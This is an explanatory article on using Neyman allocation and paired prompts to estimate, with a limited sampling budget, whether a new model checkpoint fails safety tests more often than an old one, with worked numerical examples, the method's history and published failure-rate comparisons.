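# Neyman allocation for comparing the safety failure rates of two model checkpoints

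## What is measured when two checkpoints are compared for safety

Neyman allocation, developed by the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934, is a survey sampling rule for dividing a fixed number of observations among the groups that make up a population. It takes larger samples from large groups and from groups whose members differ a lot from one another, which minimizes the random error in the final estimate. AI developers face the same kind of problem when they test whether a new version of a model breaks safety rules more often than the old one. Their test prompts are sorted into categories and they can collect only a limited number of answers, so they must decide how many prompts to take from each category.

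The versions compared here are an old checkpoint, A, and a new one, B. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, which changes the model's parameters step by step. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls checkpoints snapshots. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is the safety report a developer publishes alongside a model), Anthropic generally tests several snapshots for dangerous capabilities during training before it reaches a conclusion about the version it plans to release.

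To test each checkpoint, a tester sends it a prompt, the checkpoint generates a response, and a judge (a second model or a classifier) labels the response as a failure or not. Judges make mistakes, but we assume for now that the label is correct. What counts as a failure depends on the safety standard. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts every response as a failure unless the judge labels it both safe and coherent, so a garbled answer scores the same as a dangerous one. A laxer standard would give the same checkpoint a lower failure rate.

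A checkpoint's failure rate is its average score over a stated population of prompts, where each failure scores 1 and every other response scores 0. The population has to be stated because the failure rate is defined only for a particular population of prompts.

### The difference and its estimate

Suppose the developer sorts the population into strata, which are non-overlapping categories that together cover every prompt. Each stratum h has a weight W_h, its share of the population, so the weights sum to 1. Strata are usually topics, but *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sorts prompts and their responses by the judge's confidence score, into bands that each hold roughly the same share of the total.

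Write p_hA for the failure rate of checkpoint A in stratum h, and p_hB for that of B. The quantity the developer wants is the weighted sum of the differences:

D = Σ W_h (p_hB − p_hA)

A positive D means that the new checkpoint fails more often. The following example has three strata, and all its numbers are invented.

| Stratum | Weight | Failure rate of A | Failure rate of B | Increase | Weight × increase |
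|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Ambiguous requests | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Copyright requests | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Whole population | 1.00 | 0.067 | 0.094 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

Checkpoint A fails on 6.7% of the population and B on 9.4%, so the difference, D, is 2.7 percentage points. Copyright requests make up a tenth of the population but account for more than a third of D.

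In a real test nobody knows these rates. The developer has a budget, here 4,000 responses to generate and judge across both checkpoints, and estimates each rate from a random sample of the stratum's prompts. If A fails on 78 of 200 copyright prompts, its estimated rate there is 0.39. Put a hat on each estimated rate, and the stratified estimate of D has the same form as D itself:

D̂ = Σ W_h (p̂_hB − p̂_hA)

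Another 200 copyright prompts would have given a slightly different number, perhaps 0.42. Variance measures this kind of scatter as the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. For a yes/no outcome with rate p, the variance of a single response is p(1 − p). The standard deviation is therefore about 0.10 where a checkpoint fails 1% of the time and 0.49 where it fails 40% of the time. Its maximum is 0.50, at a failure rate of 50%.

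Averaging over n independent responses divides the variance by n. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate if the whole test were repeated many times. With 200 responses and a true rate of 0.40, the standard error is √(0.24/200), or 3.5 percentage points, and roughly two-thirds of repetitions would give an estimate within that distance of the true rate. Halving the standard error to 1.7 points takes 800 responses, four times as many, so it matters how a fixed budget of responses is allocated.

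### Why uneven samples need reweighting

A developer can sample the strata in any proportions without biasing D̂, as long as the draws within each stratum are random and every stratum with nonzero weight has at least one response. Bias here means error that remains after averaging over endless repetitions. A random sample of copyright prompts gives, on average, the true copyright failure rate, whether it holds 50 prompts or 5,000. The formula then multiplies that rate by 0.10, the stratum's share of the population, regardless of its share of the sample. Sample sizes therefore affect the spread of D̂ but not its average.

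Each response from stratum h has a weight of W_h divided by n_h, the number of responses that the checkpoint gave in that stratum. If each checkpoint answers 2,000 prompts, of which 600 are plainly harmful, 600 ambiguous and 800 copyright requests, then one response to a plainly harmful request represents 0.70/600 of the population. That is a little over nine times the weight of one response to a copyright request, which represents 0.10/800.

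The raw pooled rate, total failures divided by total responses, does not correct for oversampling the strata where failures are common. In the sample just described, A is expected to fail 6, 60 and 320 times in the three strata, for a total of 386 failures and a pooled rate of 19.3%. B is expected to fail 12, 90 and 400 times, for a pooled rate of 25.1%. Both rates are far above the true 6.7% and 9.4%, and the difference between them is 5.8 percentage points instead of the true 2.7.

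Pooled failure rates mislead even more when the two checkpoints answer different mixtures of prompts. If A's sample stays the same and B gets 1,400 plainly harmful, 400 ambiguous and 200 copyright prompts, in line with the weights, B's expected failures drop to 188, a pooled rate of 9.4% against 19.3% for A. The new checkpoint seems to have halved the failure rate, although it fails more often than A in every stratum. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and reweighting removes it. An allocation rule that follows each checkpoint's own variances will usually produce different mixtures.

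### Failure rates in a published comparison

Published failure rates spread at least as widely as the invented ones, which run from 1% to 50%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, compares five models on single-turn harmful requests, meaning one prompt and one response. It reports the share of harmless responses, and subtracting that share from 100% gives the failure rates below. These rates are for models reached through the programming interface (API) without a system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that a product places ahead of a conversation.

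| Failure rate, % | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 policy areas | 2.91 | 3.06 | 3.33 | 3.66 | 5.33 |
| Disordered eating | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.93 | 3.11 | 4.31 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Election integrity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Child safety | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |

These are finished models rather than two checkpoints from one training run, but the arithmetic for comparing them is the same. Many of the cells are at or near zero. Fable 5.1's 0.33% on the election test is one failure in 300 harmful prompts. Other test sets look similar. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three tries.

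The overall rate for Fable 5.1 is higher than its rate in any of the four categories listed, so at least one other policy area must have a considerably higher rate. Anthropic attributes most of the 1.67-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, its previous release, to illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. If all 16 areas had equal weight, the rate for illegal substances would have to rise by more than 13 points to account for more than half of that gap. Some of this increase reflects strict grading, as the judge flagged many responses for giving procedural detail even though they actively discouraged drug use.

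Failure rates are much higher in long conversations. When a simulated user pressed the model over several turns about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved inappropriately in 40% of conversations and Opus 5 in 31%, compared with less than 1% for both on single prompts. Anthropic grades conversations in each risk area with a separate rubric and warns against comparing scores across areas. The same problem affects D, because a weighted sum treats failures in different strata as the same kind of event.

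The table also includes an unintended check on noise, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model released with two levels of safeguards, and Anthropic ran these tests without its production safeguards. Their measured self-harm failure rates were still 0.66% and 0.33%, with margins of error of 0.30 and 0.22 percentage points. This twofold difference is presumably sampling error, and a developer comparing two checkpoints at rates this low has to expect similar gaps.

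### Who sets the weights

Neyman's rule takes the weights as given. Somebody must first define D by deciding which failures matter and how much, and the rule can then be used to estimate D with few samples.

The most literal choice is to weight each stratum by its share of the relevant requests in deployment traffic. If 70% of them are plainly harmful, that stratum gets a weight of 0.70. D is then the predicted change in the share of relevant requests that end in failure. A developer might instead weight every stratum equally, so that a rare one still has a noticeable effect on the total. In the invented example, equal weights raise D from 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points because copyright requests now count for a third of the total.

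The developer might instead weight failures by severity, counting a failure on a plainly harmful request ten times as much as a copyright failure, and one on an ambiguous request three times as much. If the developer multiplies these scores by the traffic shares and rescales the results to sum to 1, D falls to 1.4 points, though it is then a severity-weighted index and no longer a plain share of responses. The same two checkpoints can give a D of 1.4 or 5.3, depending on the weights.

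In that example, B is worse everywhere, so the sign of the difference doesn't depend on the weights. In real comparisons it often does. On Anthropic's consumer site, claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the overall failure rate was 0.47% for Fable 5.1 and 1.46% for Opus 5. Fable 5.1, the newer model, is therefore 0.99 points better on the site, but it is 1.67 points worse on the bare API. If the two settings are treated as strata, Fable 5.1 is worse overall when the bare API has more than about 37% of the weight and better when it has less, and more sampling can't settle which answer is right.

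Traffic weights also require prompts that resemble traffic, and the prompts in safety test sets often do not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes benchmarks that OpenAI built around cases its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Reweighting can correct the proportions between strata, but it cannot make the prompts within a stratum typical if someone chose them for being hard.

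The way prompts are chosen can also bias a comparison. OpenAI notes that two of its earlier models score lower than Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), and that this is to be expected because the attackers who generated the prompts were targeting earlier models. Similarly, if a developer fills the strata with prompts that A is known to fail, B can look safer merely because nobody selected the prompts against B. The standard error of the stratified estimate will not account for this bias.

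## How Neyman allocation divides a budget across strata

Once the weights have fixed what the developer is estimating, Neyman's rule sets how many responses to collect from each stratum. The rule is easiest to follow for a single checkpoint, and comparing two takes a further step, so we start with checkpoint A from the invented example and give it half the budget, 2,000 responses.

Proportional allocation gives each stratum a share of the sample equal to its weight. For A, that means 1,400 plainly harmful prompts, 400 ambiguous ones and 200 copyright requests. Every prompt then has the same chance of selection, which the English statistician Arthur Bowley insisted on in the 1920s, according to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a Statistics Canada review. But some strata need less measuring than others. A handles 99 in 100 plainly harmful requests safely, so most of those 1,400 responses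 are alike, while only 200 responses go to copyright requests, where A's behavior is hardest to predict.

### Deriving the rule

Let S_h be the within-stratum standard deviation, the spread of the outcome among the prompts of stratum h. With n_h independent responses, the stratum's estimated failure rate has variance S_h²/n_h. The overall estimate multiplies that rate by W_h, which multiplies its variance by W_h². Because the developer samples each stratum separately, the variances add up:

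V = Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h

The goal is to choose sample sizes that minimize V and add up to a fixed total, n. *TS-Neyman* (2026) points out that in practice S_h is unknown before the test and the developer has to estimate it, but we assume for now that the true values are known.

One more response from stratum h lowers V by about W_h² S_h²/n_h². Under proportional allocation, an extra copyright response from A lowers V about 24 times as much as an extra plainly harmful one, so the developer gains by giving up a harmful prompt for a copyright prompt. Each swap gains less than the one before, and swapping stops paying when an extra response is worth the same in every stratum:

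W_h² S_h² / n_h² = λ

The constant λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the problem, roughly the amount by which V would fall if the total budget grew by one response. Taking square roots gives n_h = W_h S_h/√λ, so each sample size is proportional to the stratum's weight times its standard deviation. Scaling the sizes to add up to n gives Neyman allocation:

n_h = n × W_h S_h / Σ W_k S_k

The sum runs over all strata. Substituting these sizes into V gives the minimum variance:

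V_min = (Σ W_h S_h)² / n

The swapping argument shows only that no small change helps. To rule out a better allocation somewhere else, multiply V by n and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

n V = (Σ n_h)(Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h) ≥ (Σ W_h S_h)²

The two sides are equal only when n_h is proportional to W_h S_h. Kadane, in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata*, traces this short proof to a 1954 paper by Stuart.

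### Tschuprow and Neyman

Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, split the variance into three terms, of which only the middle one depends on how the statistician divides the sample. That term is never negative, and it is zero when each stratum's sample size is proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation. Neyman had in mind a survey of the Polish working class by the Institute for Social Problems in Warsaw. Workers were numerous in some districts and almost absent in others, so the standard deviations varied widely between strata, which made it worthwhile to depart from sampling in proportion to stratum size.

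The Russian statistician Alexander Tschuprow (also spelled Tchouproff) had published the formula in the journal *Metron* in 1923, 11 years before Neyman, who did not cite him. *On the history of certain early key concepts in Sampling Theory* (Rao, 2016) reprints a 1952 note in which Neyman acknowledged Tschuprow's priority and apologized for the oversight. Rao proposes the name "Tschuprow–Neyman allocation". The idea may be older still, since Kadane cites historical work that traces it to an 1883 paper by Gram.

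Fienberg and Tanur (1995), in *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, argue that Neyman's paper caught on because it gave survey planners a recipe, whereas Tschuprow's papers were abstract and far from any application. They also note that Leon Isserlis, who had publicly accused Neyman in 1927 of ignoring Tschuprow's earlier work, took part in the discussion of the 1934 paper without noticing that Neyman had ignored it again.

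### Yes/no outcomes and the worked example

For a failure label, S_h is the square root of p_h(1 − p_h), which varies little at moderate failure rates. It stays between about 0.46 and 0.50 for rates from 30% to 70%, and is still 0.40 at 20%. When failures are rare, 1 − p_h is nearly 1, so S_h is close to the square root of p_h. If two strata have equal weight and low failure rates, one that fails a hundred times as often as the other should therefore get only about ten times as many responses.

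For checkpoint A, the products W_h S_h are 0.0696 for plainly harmful requests, 0.0600 for ambiguous ones and 0.0490 for copyright requests. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.1786, gives the strata 39.0%, 33.6% and 27.4% of the sample. The plainly harmful stratum gets the most responses despite its 1% failure rate because it makes up 70% of the population. The table compares this allocation with three other ways of dividing 2,000 responses.

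| Design | Plainly harmful | Ambiguous | Copyright | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstratified | about 1,400 | about 400 | about 200 | 0.559 |
| Proportional | 1,400 | 400 | 200 | 0.495 |
| Equal | 667 | 667 | 666 | 0.403 |
| Neyman | 780 | 672 | 548 | 0.399 |

In the unstratified design, the developer draws 2,000 prompts at random from the whole population and leaves the number from each stratum to chance. To match the precision of Neyman allocation, this design would need about 3,900 responses, and proportional allocation would need about 3,070. Equal allocation is almost as precise as Neyman allocation here only because the three products are similar. If there were a fourth stratum with a tiny weight, an equal split would waste a quarter of the budget on it.

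Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, give expressions for the two gains. Moving from unstratified sampling to proportional allocation lowers the variance by about

Σ W_h (p_h − p)² / n

where p is the overall failure rate. It therefore helps most when the strata have very different failure rates. Moving from proportional to Neyman allocation lowers the variance by a further

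Σ W_h (S_h − S̄)² / n

where S̄ is the weighted average of the standard deviations. If the strata all have the same standard deviation, this second gain is zero and the two allocations coincide. For A, the variance falls by 22% in the first step and by another 35% in the second.

Sampling each stratum in proportion to the number of failures expected there, W_h p_h, removes all the benefit of stratification. For A, this means 209 plainly harmful prompts, 597 ambiguous ones and 1,194 copyright requests. Substituting these sizes into V gives p(1 − p)/n, which is exactly the variance of unstratified sampling. The same result holds for any weights and failure rates. This allocation may still be good for collecting examples of failures, but it is poor for estimating how often they happen.

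### Unequal costs, rounding and small strata

Some responses cost more than others, since checking a long reply for copied text takes more work than checking a two-line refusal. If a response from stratum h costs c_h, the developer should compare how much each unit of money reduces the variance in each stratum, and n_h is then proportional to W_h S_h/√c_h by the same argument as before. Rao credits this version to the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, who introduced such costs into survey planning in the 1930s.

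Suppose each copyright response costs 4 units, every other response costs 1, and A's budget is 2,000 units. The best plan is then about 612 plainly harmful, 527 ambiguous and 215 copyright responses, with a standard error of 0.509 points. Keeping the original Neyman proportions would allow only about 1,100 responses and give a standard error of 0.539 points.

The formula also produces fractional sample sizes. A's are 779.8, 671.7 and 548.5, and rounding them has almost no effect on the variance. Rounding matters more with very small samples, and Kadane gives a method that uses only whole numbers. It starts with one response per stratum and adds responses one at a time, always to the stratum where one more lowers the variance most per unit of cost. Raising a stratum's sample from j − 1 to j lowers V by W_h² S_h²/(j(j − 1)). If costs are equal, A's fourth response comes from the plainly harmful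 stratum, its fifth from the ambiguous one and its sixth from the copyright one.

Kadane devised this method for an audit of a government database, where his cost estimates could have been wrong by a factor of five. Whenever the auditors stop sampling, no other allocation that costs the same or less has a smaller variance. A developer who can't predict the cost of judging could also use the method, as long as the decision to stop doesn't depend on the results.

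The rule sometimes allocates more prompts to a stratum than it contains. Kadane advises taking all of that stratum's prompts, reapplying the rule to the remaining strata with the remaining budget, and repeating if another stratum runs out. If only 300 copyright prompts exist, the rule assigns 913 of the other 1,700 responses to the plainly harmful stratum and 787 to the ambiguous one.

If the 300 copyright prompts are a random sample of a much larger stream of requests, they contribute sampling error, and the overall standard error is 0.423 points. If they are the entire stratum, and A always answers a given prompt in the same way, the developer has measured A's failure rate in that stratum exactly. Only the other two strata then contribute error, and the standard error drops to 0.314 points (assuming that both have many more prompts than the test uses).

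### The price of a wrong allocation

Since nobody knows the standard deviations exactly, the real allocation will miss the optimum. The loss is easy to calculate. Let q_h be the optimal share of the sample for stratum h and a_h the share it actually gets. By definition W_h S_h equals q_h times Σ W_k S_k, and putting this into V along with n_h = a_h n gives

V / V_min = Σ q_h² / a_h

Because both sets of shares add up to 1, the same ratio equals 1 + Σ (a_h − q_h)²/a_h. The loss therefore grows with the square of the errors, so if every share is off by about a tenth of its proper size, the variance rises by only about 1%.

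Larger mistakes are often tolerable too. If the developer halves A's copyright sample, from 548 to 274, and spreads the freed responses over the other two strata in their existing ratio, the variance rises by 16%. But if the copyright sample shrinks to 55 responses, a tenth of its optimal size, the variance more than triples.

Underestimating the failure rate of a large, mostly safe stratum raises the variance much more than misjudging a stratum that fails often, because the standard deviation changes proportionally more at low failure rates. Suppose the developer believes that A fails on 20% of copyright requests when the true rate is 40%. The standard deviation differs little between those rates, and the resulting allocation raises the variance by less than 1%. If the developer instead gets the copyright rate right but assumes a failure rate of 0.1% on plainly harmful requests when the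 true rate is 1%, that stratum gets 337 responses instead of 780, and the variance rises by 35%.

Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can give a larger variance than proportional sampling. He advised sampling in proportion to stratum size when the statistician does not yet know which characteristics a survey will study. Similar advice applies to a safety test that reports many kinds of failure from one sample, because the best allocation for one kind may be bad for another.

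*Optimizing a mixed allocation*, another Statistics Canada article, studies allocations between the proportional and the Neyman one, and proves that variance rises slowly near the optimum. For A, the allocation halfway between the two is 1,090 plainly harmful, 536 ambiguous and 374 copyright responses. Its variance is 10% above the minimum, compared with 53% for proportional allocation. A developer who doesn't trust the estimated standard deviations can use this halfway allocation and still get most of the reduction in variance.

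### What happened in tests on classifiers

Fogliato and colleagues tested these designs by estimating the accuracy of CLIP, an image classifier, on a wide range of datasets. As in a safety test, each answer is either right or wrong, and checking it costs money. They predicted the probability that CLIP would get each image right, grouped images with similar predictions into ten strata, and used the same predictions to calculate the standard deviations for Neyman allocation.

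The predictions came from either CLIP's own confidence scores or those of a larger, more accurate version of CLIP. In one variant, they also calibrated the larger model's scores, adjusting them so that, for example, CLIP was right on about 80% of the images scored at 0.8. The table shows the mean squared error of the accuracy estimate on five of the datasets, relative to simple random sampling. Values below 1 are improvements.

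| Dataset | CLIP's own scores: proportional | CLIP's own scores: Neyman | Larger model, calibrated: proportional | Larger model, calibrated: Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Pascal VOC 2007 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.95 | 1.38 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| DMLab Frames | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 1.01 |

On CIFAR-10, with good predictions, Neyman allocation cut the error to a fifth of that from simple random sampling and about half of that from proportional allocation. The pattern was similar on Stanford Cars. CLIP made few mistakes on the car pictures with high scores, so proportional allocation used too many labels on them.

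No design helped on DMLab Frames. The scores barely distinguished the images that CLIP got right from those it got wrong, so the strata had similar accuracies and standard deviations, and both gains in the formulas above were close to zero.

On Pascal VOC and ImageNet-A, Neyman allocation using CLIP's own scores did worse than simple random sampling, by 38% on ImageNet-A. Fogliato and colleagues traced the problem on Pascal VOC to the stratum with scores near 1. Neyman allocation gave it too few labels because the scores implied that CLIP was almost always right there, but its results actually varied considerably. This is the same mistake as putting the failure rate on plainly harmful requests at 0.1% when it is 1%. Proportional allocation avoided this problem because it doesn't use the predicted standard deviations.

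They recommend stratifying in every case, using proportional allocation by default, and considering Neyman allocation when the predictions are well calibrated. The calibrated results are somewhat optimistic, though, because they calibrated the scores using the correct labels for a random half of each dataset, which a developer who can afford only a hundred or so labels doesn't have. They also warn that Neyman allocation can backfire when the test data differ from the data behind the predictions. A developer who plans a test of a new checkpoint from the failure rates of an old one runs a similar risk.

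### Use on language models

A stratum can be as small as a single question. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, uses Neyman allocation to decide how many times to query a language model on each question. Questions on which the model's performance varies more from one rewording to the next get more queries.

In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested larger strata on four benchmarks with verifiable answers. They had a smaller or weaker model answer every question ten times, and grouped the questions by how much its answers differed in meaning. They used the average agreement among the ten answers in place of p_h in the formula for the standard deviation. With 70 labels, this method lowered the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with simple random sampling. On average, it reached the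 same precision with 22.9% fewer labels.

These gains are far smaller than the best gains on images, and the method is also much more cautious. Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation so that a stratum where the small model always agrees with itself still gets a reasonable sample. A yes/no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so one stratum's sampling rate can be at most 1.25/0.75, or about 1.7, times another's, apart from rounding. Under the pure rule, A's copyright stratum has nearly five times the sampling rate of the plainly harmful one.

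## Allocation for a difference: separate prompts and shared prompts

To compare checkpoints A and B, we can have each answer its own random sample of prompts or have both answer the same prompts. A budget of 4,000 responses allows either about 2,000 separate prompts for each checkpoint or 2,000 shared prompts, each answered by both. Both designs give unbiased estimates of D, but their variances and best allocations differ.

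### Separate prompts

Let n_hA and n_hB be the numbers of prompts from stratum h that go to A and to B, and let S_hA and S_hB be the within-stratum standard deviations of their outcomes. The two samples are independent, so the variance of the estimated difference is the sum of the two checkpoints' variances:

V = Σ W_h² S_hA² / n_hA + Σ W_h² S_hB² / n_hB

Although D subtracts A's failure rate from B's, the variances still add, because an error in either rate scatters the difference equally. The problem therefore has the same form as for one checkpoint, but with six cells to fill instead of three. The same rule applies to each cell, with k standing for A or B:

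n_hk = n × W_h S_hk / Σ W_h (S_hA + S_hB)

and the minimum variance is

V_min = (Σ W_h (S_hA + S_hB))² / n

For the invented example, the rule gives these sample sizes:

| Stratum | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 700 | 985 |
| Ambiguous | 603 | 718 |
| Copyright | 492 | 502 |
| Total | 1,795 | 2,205 |

Checkpoint B gets more prompts than A in every stratum because its failure rates are closer to 50%. On plainly harmful requests, B fails twice as often as A but gets only about 1.4 times as many prompts. The standard error of the difference is 0.629 percentage points.

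If the total for each checkpoint is fixed in advance, for instance because two teams have equal budgets, the developer can apply the one-checkpoint rule to A and B separately. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) does this for the two arms of an experiment. With 2,000 responses each, A gets the 780, 672 and 548 prompts worked out earlier, and B gets 893, 651 and 456. The standard error is 0.633 points, almost the same as before.

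### How much an unequal split can gain

Experimenters face the same question when they divide people between a treatment and a control group. If the outcomes in the two groups have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B, the variance of the estimated treatment effect is smallest when the group sizes are proportional to σ_A and σ_B. *Revisiting Optimal Proportions for Binary Responses* (Pin, Villar and Rosenberger, 2025) traces this rule for clinical trials to Tschuprow, Neyman and the American statistician Herbert Robbins. For a yes/no outcome, the ratio of group B's size to group A's is √(p_B(1 − p_B)) to √(p_A(1 − p_A)).

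*CLIP-OGD* (Dai, Gradu and Harshaw, 2023) credits Robbins (1952) with naming adaptive sampling as one of the pressing open problems in statistics. Later designs adjust the split as results arrive.

But an equal split is hard to beat by much. Zhao (2023), in *Adaptive Neyman Allocation*, proves that its variance is never more than twice the minimum, and it reaches that limit only when one group's outcomes don't vary at all. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, gives the excess as a fraction of the minimum variance:

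(σ_B − σ_A)² / (σ_B + σ_A)²

The same expression applies to two checkpoints tested across several strata. If the developer uses Neyman allocation within each checkpoint, σ_k is the sum of W_h S_hk over the strata. In the example, these sums are 0.179 for A and 0.219 for B, so an equal split has a variance only 1.0% above the minimum. The optimal split saves the developer about 42 responses out of 4,000.

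Larger gaps between standard deviations occur in other fields. Zhao uses data from a social media site that compared two advertising strategies, where clicks per million views had a standard deviation of 24,850 under one strategy and 12,256 under the other. By Yamin's formula, an equal split would give a variance about 11.5% above the minimum. For rare failures, a twofold gap in standard deviations means one checkpoint fails about four times as often as the other. Developers comparing consecutive checkpoints will usually be looking for much smaller differences.

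Varying the allocation across strata reduces the variance much more than varying it between checkpoints. In the example, the standard deviation ranges from 0.10 to 0.50 across strata, but within any one stratum checkpoint B's is at most 1.4 times checkpoint A's. If the developer starts with 2,000 prompts per checkpoint, allocated in proportion to the stratum weights, switching to Neyman allocation across the strata lowers the variance by 29%. Then splitting the budget unequally between the checkpoints lowers it by another 1%.

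Yamin found something similar in simulations based on four field experiments. Balanced assignment raised the variance by at most 0.84% in the two-group designs, but by up to 5.59% in the stratified design, which has more sample sizes to set.

An equal split is also safer. If the developer expects B never to fail after new safety training, B's estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula assigns it no prompts, so the developer could not find out whether the training had worked.

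### Shared prompts

When both checkpoints answer the same prompt, the developer can score the pair of responses. The score is 1 if only B fails, −1 if only A fails, and 0 if both fail or neither does. Pairs with a nonzero score are called discordant. Let b_h be the probability that only B fails on a random prompt from stratum h, and c_h the probability that only A fails.

The average score is b_h − c_h, which equals p_hB − p_hA because the prompts that both checkpoints fail cancel out. The squared score is 1 for a discordant pair and 0 for any other, so it averages b_h + c_h. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average. Writing T_h for the standard deviation of the score,

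T_h² = b_h + c_h − (b_h − c_h)²

With m_h pairs from each stratum, the variance of the estimated difference is Σ W_h² T_h²/m_h. This is the one-checkpoint formula with T_h in place of S_h, so the best allocation of m pairs is

m_h = m × W_h T_h / Σ W_k T_k

To apply this to the example, we need to know how often both checkpoints fail on the same prompt, which we can't calculate from their separate failure rates. The values below are again invented but match the failure rates used so far.

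| Stratum | Only B fails | Only A fails | Both fail | T_h | Neyman allocation, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.118 | 891 |
| Ambiguous | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.296 | 639 |
| Copyright | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.436 | 470 |

The next table compares the standard errors of the two designs, in percentage points. Every entry uses 4,000 responses in total. In the first column, each checkpoint answers 2,000 prompts, except in the last row, where B gets the larger share calculated above.

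| Allocation | Separate prompts | Shared prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unstratified | 0.859 | 0.485 |
| Proportional | 0.752 | 0.481 |
| Equal across strata | 0.649 | 0.428 |
| Neyman | 0.629 | 0.414 |

Here, shared prompts without strata give a smaller standard error than the best allocation of separate prompts. To match the standard error of 0.414 points from Neyman allocation with shared prompts, a developer using separate prompts would need about 9,200 responses instead of 4,000.

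Proportional allocation lowers the variance by 23% with separate prompts but by less than 2% with pairs. Most of its usual benefit comes from removing the variation between easy and hard strata, and subtracting A's result from B's on the same prompt already removes most of that variation. The difference itself also varies between strata, but only from 1 point on plainly harmful requests to 10 points on copyright requests. Neyman allocation still gives a variance 26% below that of proportional allocation, because the share of discordant pairs varies a lot between strata.

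### Disagreement determines the allocation

With shared prompts, a stratum needs many pairs if the checkpoints often disagree there, even if failures are fairly rare. Suppose each checkpoint fails on half the prompts in one stratum, but on nearly the same half, so they disagree on only 2% of pairs. In another stratum of equal weight, each checkpoint fails on 5% of prompts, but A's failures are independent of B's, so they disagree on 9.5% of pairs. The second stratum should get more than twice as many pairs as the first, whereas an allocation based on failure rates alone would give more pairs to the first.

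In the worked example, this distinction hardly affects the result. If a developer knew only A's failure rates and divided the 2,000 pairs in the proportions that are best for A alone, the variance would be 1.4% above the minimum. The two checkpoints' failures overlap to a similar degree in all three strata, so the strata where A varies most are roughly those where A and B disagree most.

That may not hold after training aimed at one kind of request. If a developer retrains the model on copyright and assumes that nothing else has changed, the formula puts nearly all the pairs in the copyright stratum. This is efficient if the assumption is correct, but the test would have few pairs in the ambiguous stratum to detect whether the training also made B worse there.

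### Why pairing reduces the variance

The gain from pairing depends on covariance, which measures how far the two checkpoints tend to fail on the same prompts. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, writes the variance of a paired difference in a form that makes this visible. In the notation used here,

T_h² = S_hA² + S_hB² − 2 Cov_h

For yes/no outcomes, the covariance is the probability that both checkpoints fail minus the product of their failure rates. On copyright requests it is 0.35 − 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.15. The variance of the paired score is therefore 0.24 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.19, which matches the value from the discordant pairs. With separate prompts the covariance is zero, so the corresponding variance is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49.

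Pairing therefore beats an equal split of separate prompts whenever the covariance is positive. Within a single stratum, it also beats the best unequal split if the covariance exceeds (S_hB − S_hA)²/4. For plainly harmful requests, the covariance is 0.0078, which is above this threshold of about 0.0004.

The gain from sharing prompts depends on how much the two checkpoints' failures overlap. If A's and B's failures were independent within each stratum, the best allocation of pairs would have a standard error of 0.634 points, no better than separate prompts. If B fails on every prompt that A fails and on some others too, c_h is zero in every stratum and the standard error falls to 0.320 points. Checkpoints saved close together in training probably overlap more than unrelated models do, but the developer has to measure the overlap.

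Pairing also saves work if A has already been tested and the developer kept the prompts and labels, because only B's responses to those prompts need to be generated and judged. Both sets of labels have to use the same safety standard, though, since judging B more strictly would look like a safety regression.

### McNemar's test

Discordant pairs are also the basis of McNemar's test, a standard test from 1947 for comparing two yes/no outcomes on the same subjects. It ignores the prompts on which both checkpoints fail or both succeed. If the checkpoints have equal failure rates, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, so the number that only B fails should behave like the number of heads in a series of fair coin flips. With x pairs that only B fails and y that only A fails, the test statistic is

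(x − y)² / (x + y)

In an unstratified sample of 2,000 pairs from the example, we expect B alone to fail on about 75 prompts and A alone on about 21. The statistic is then about 30, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

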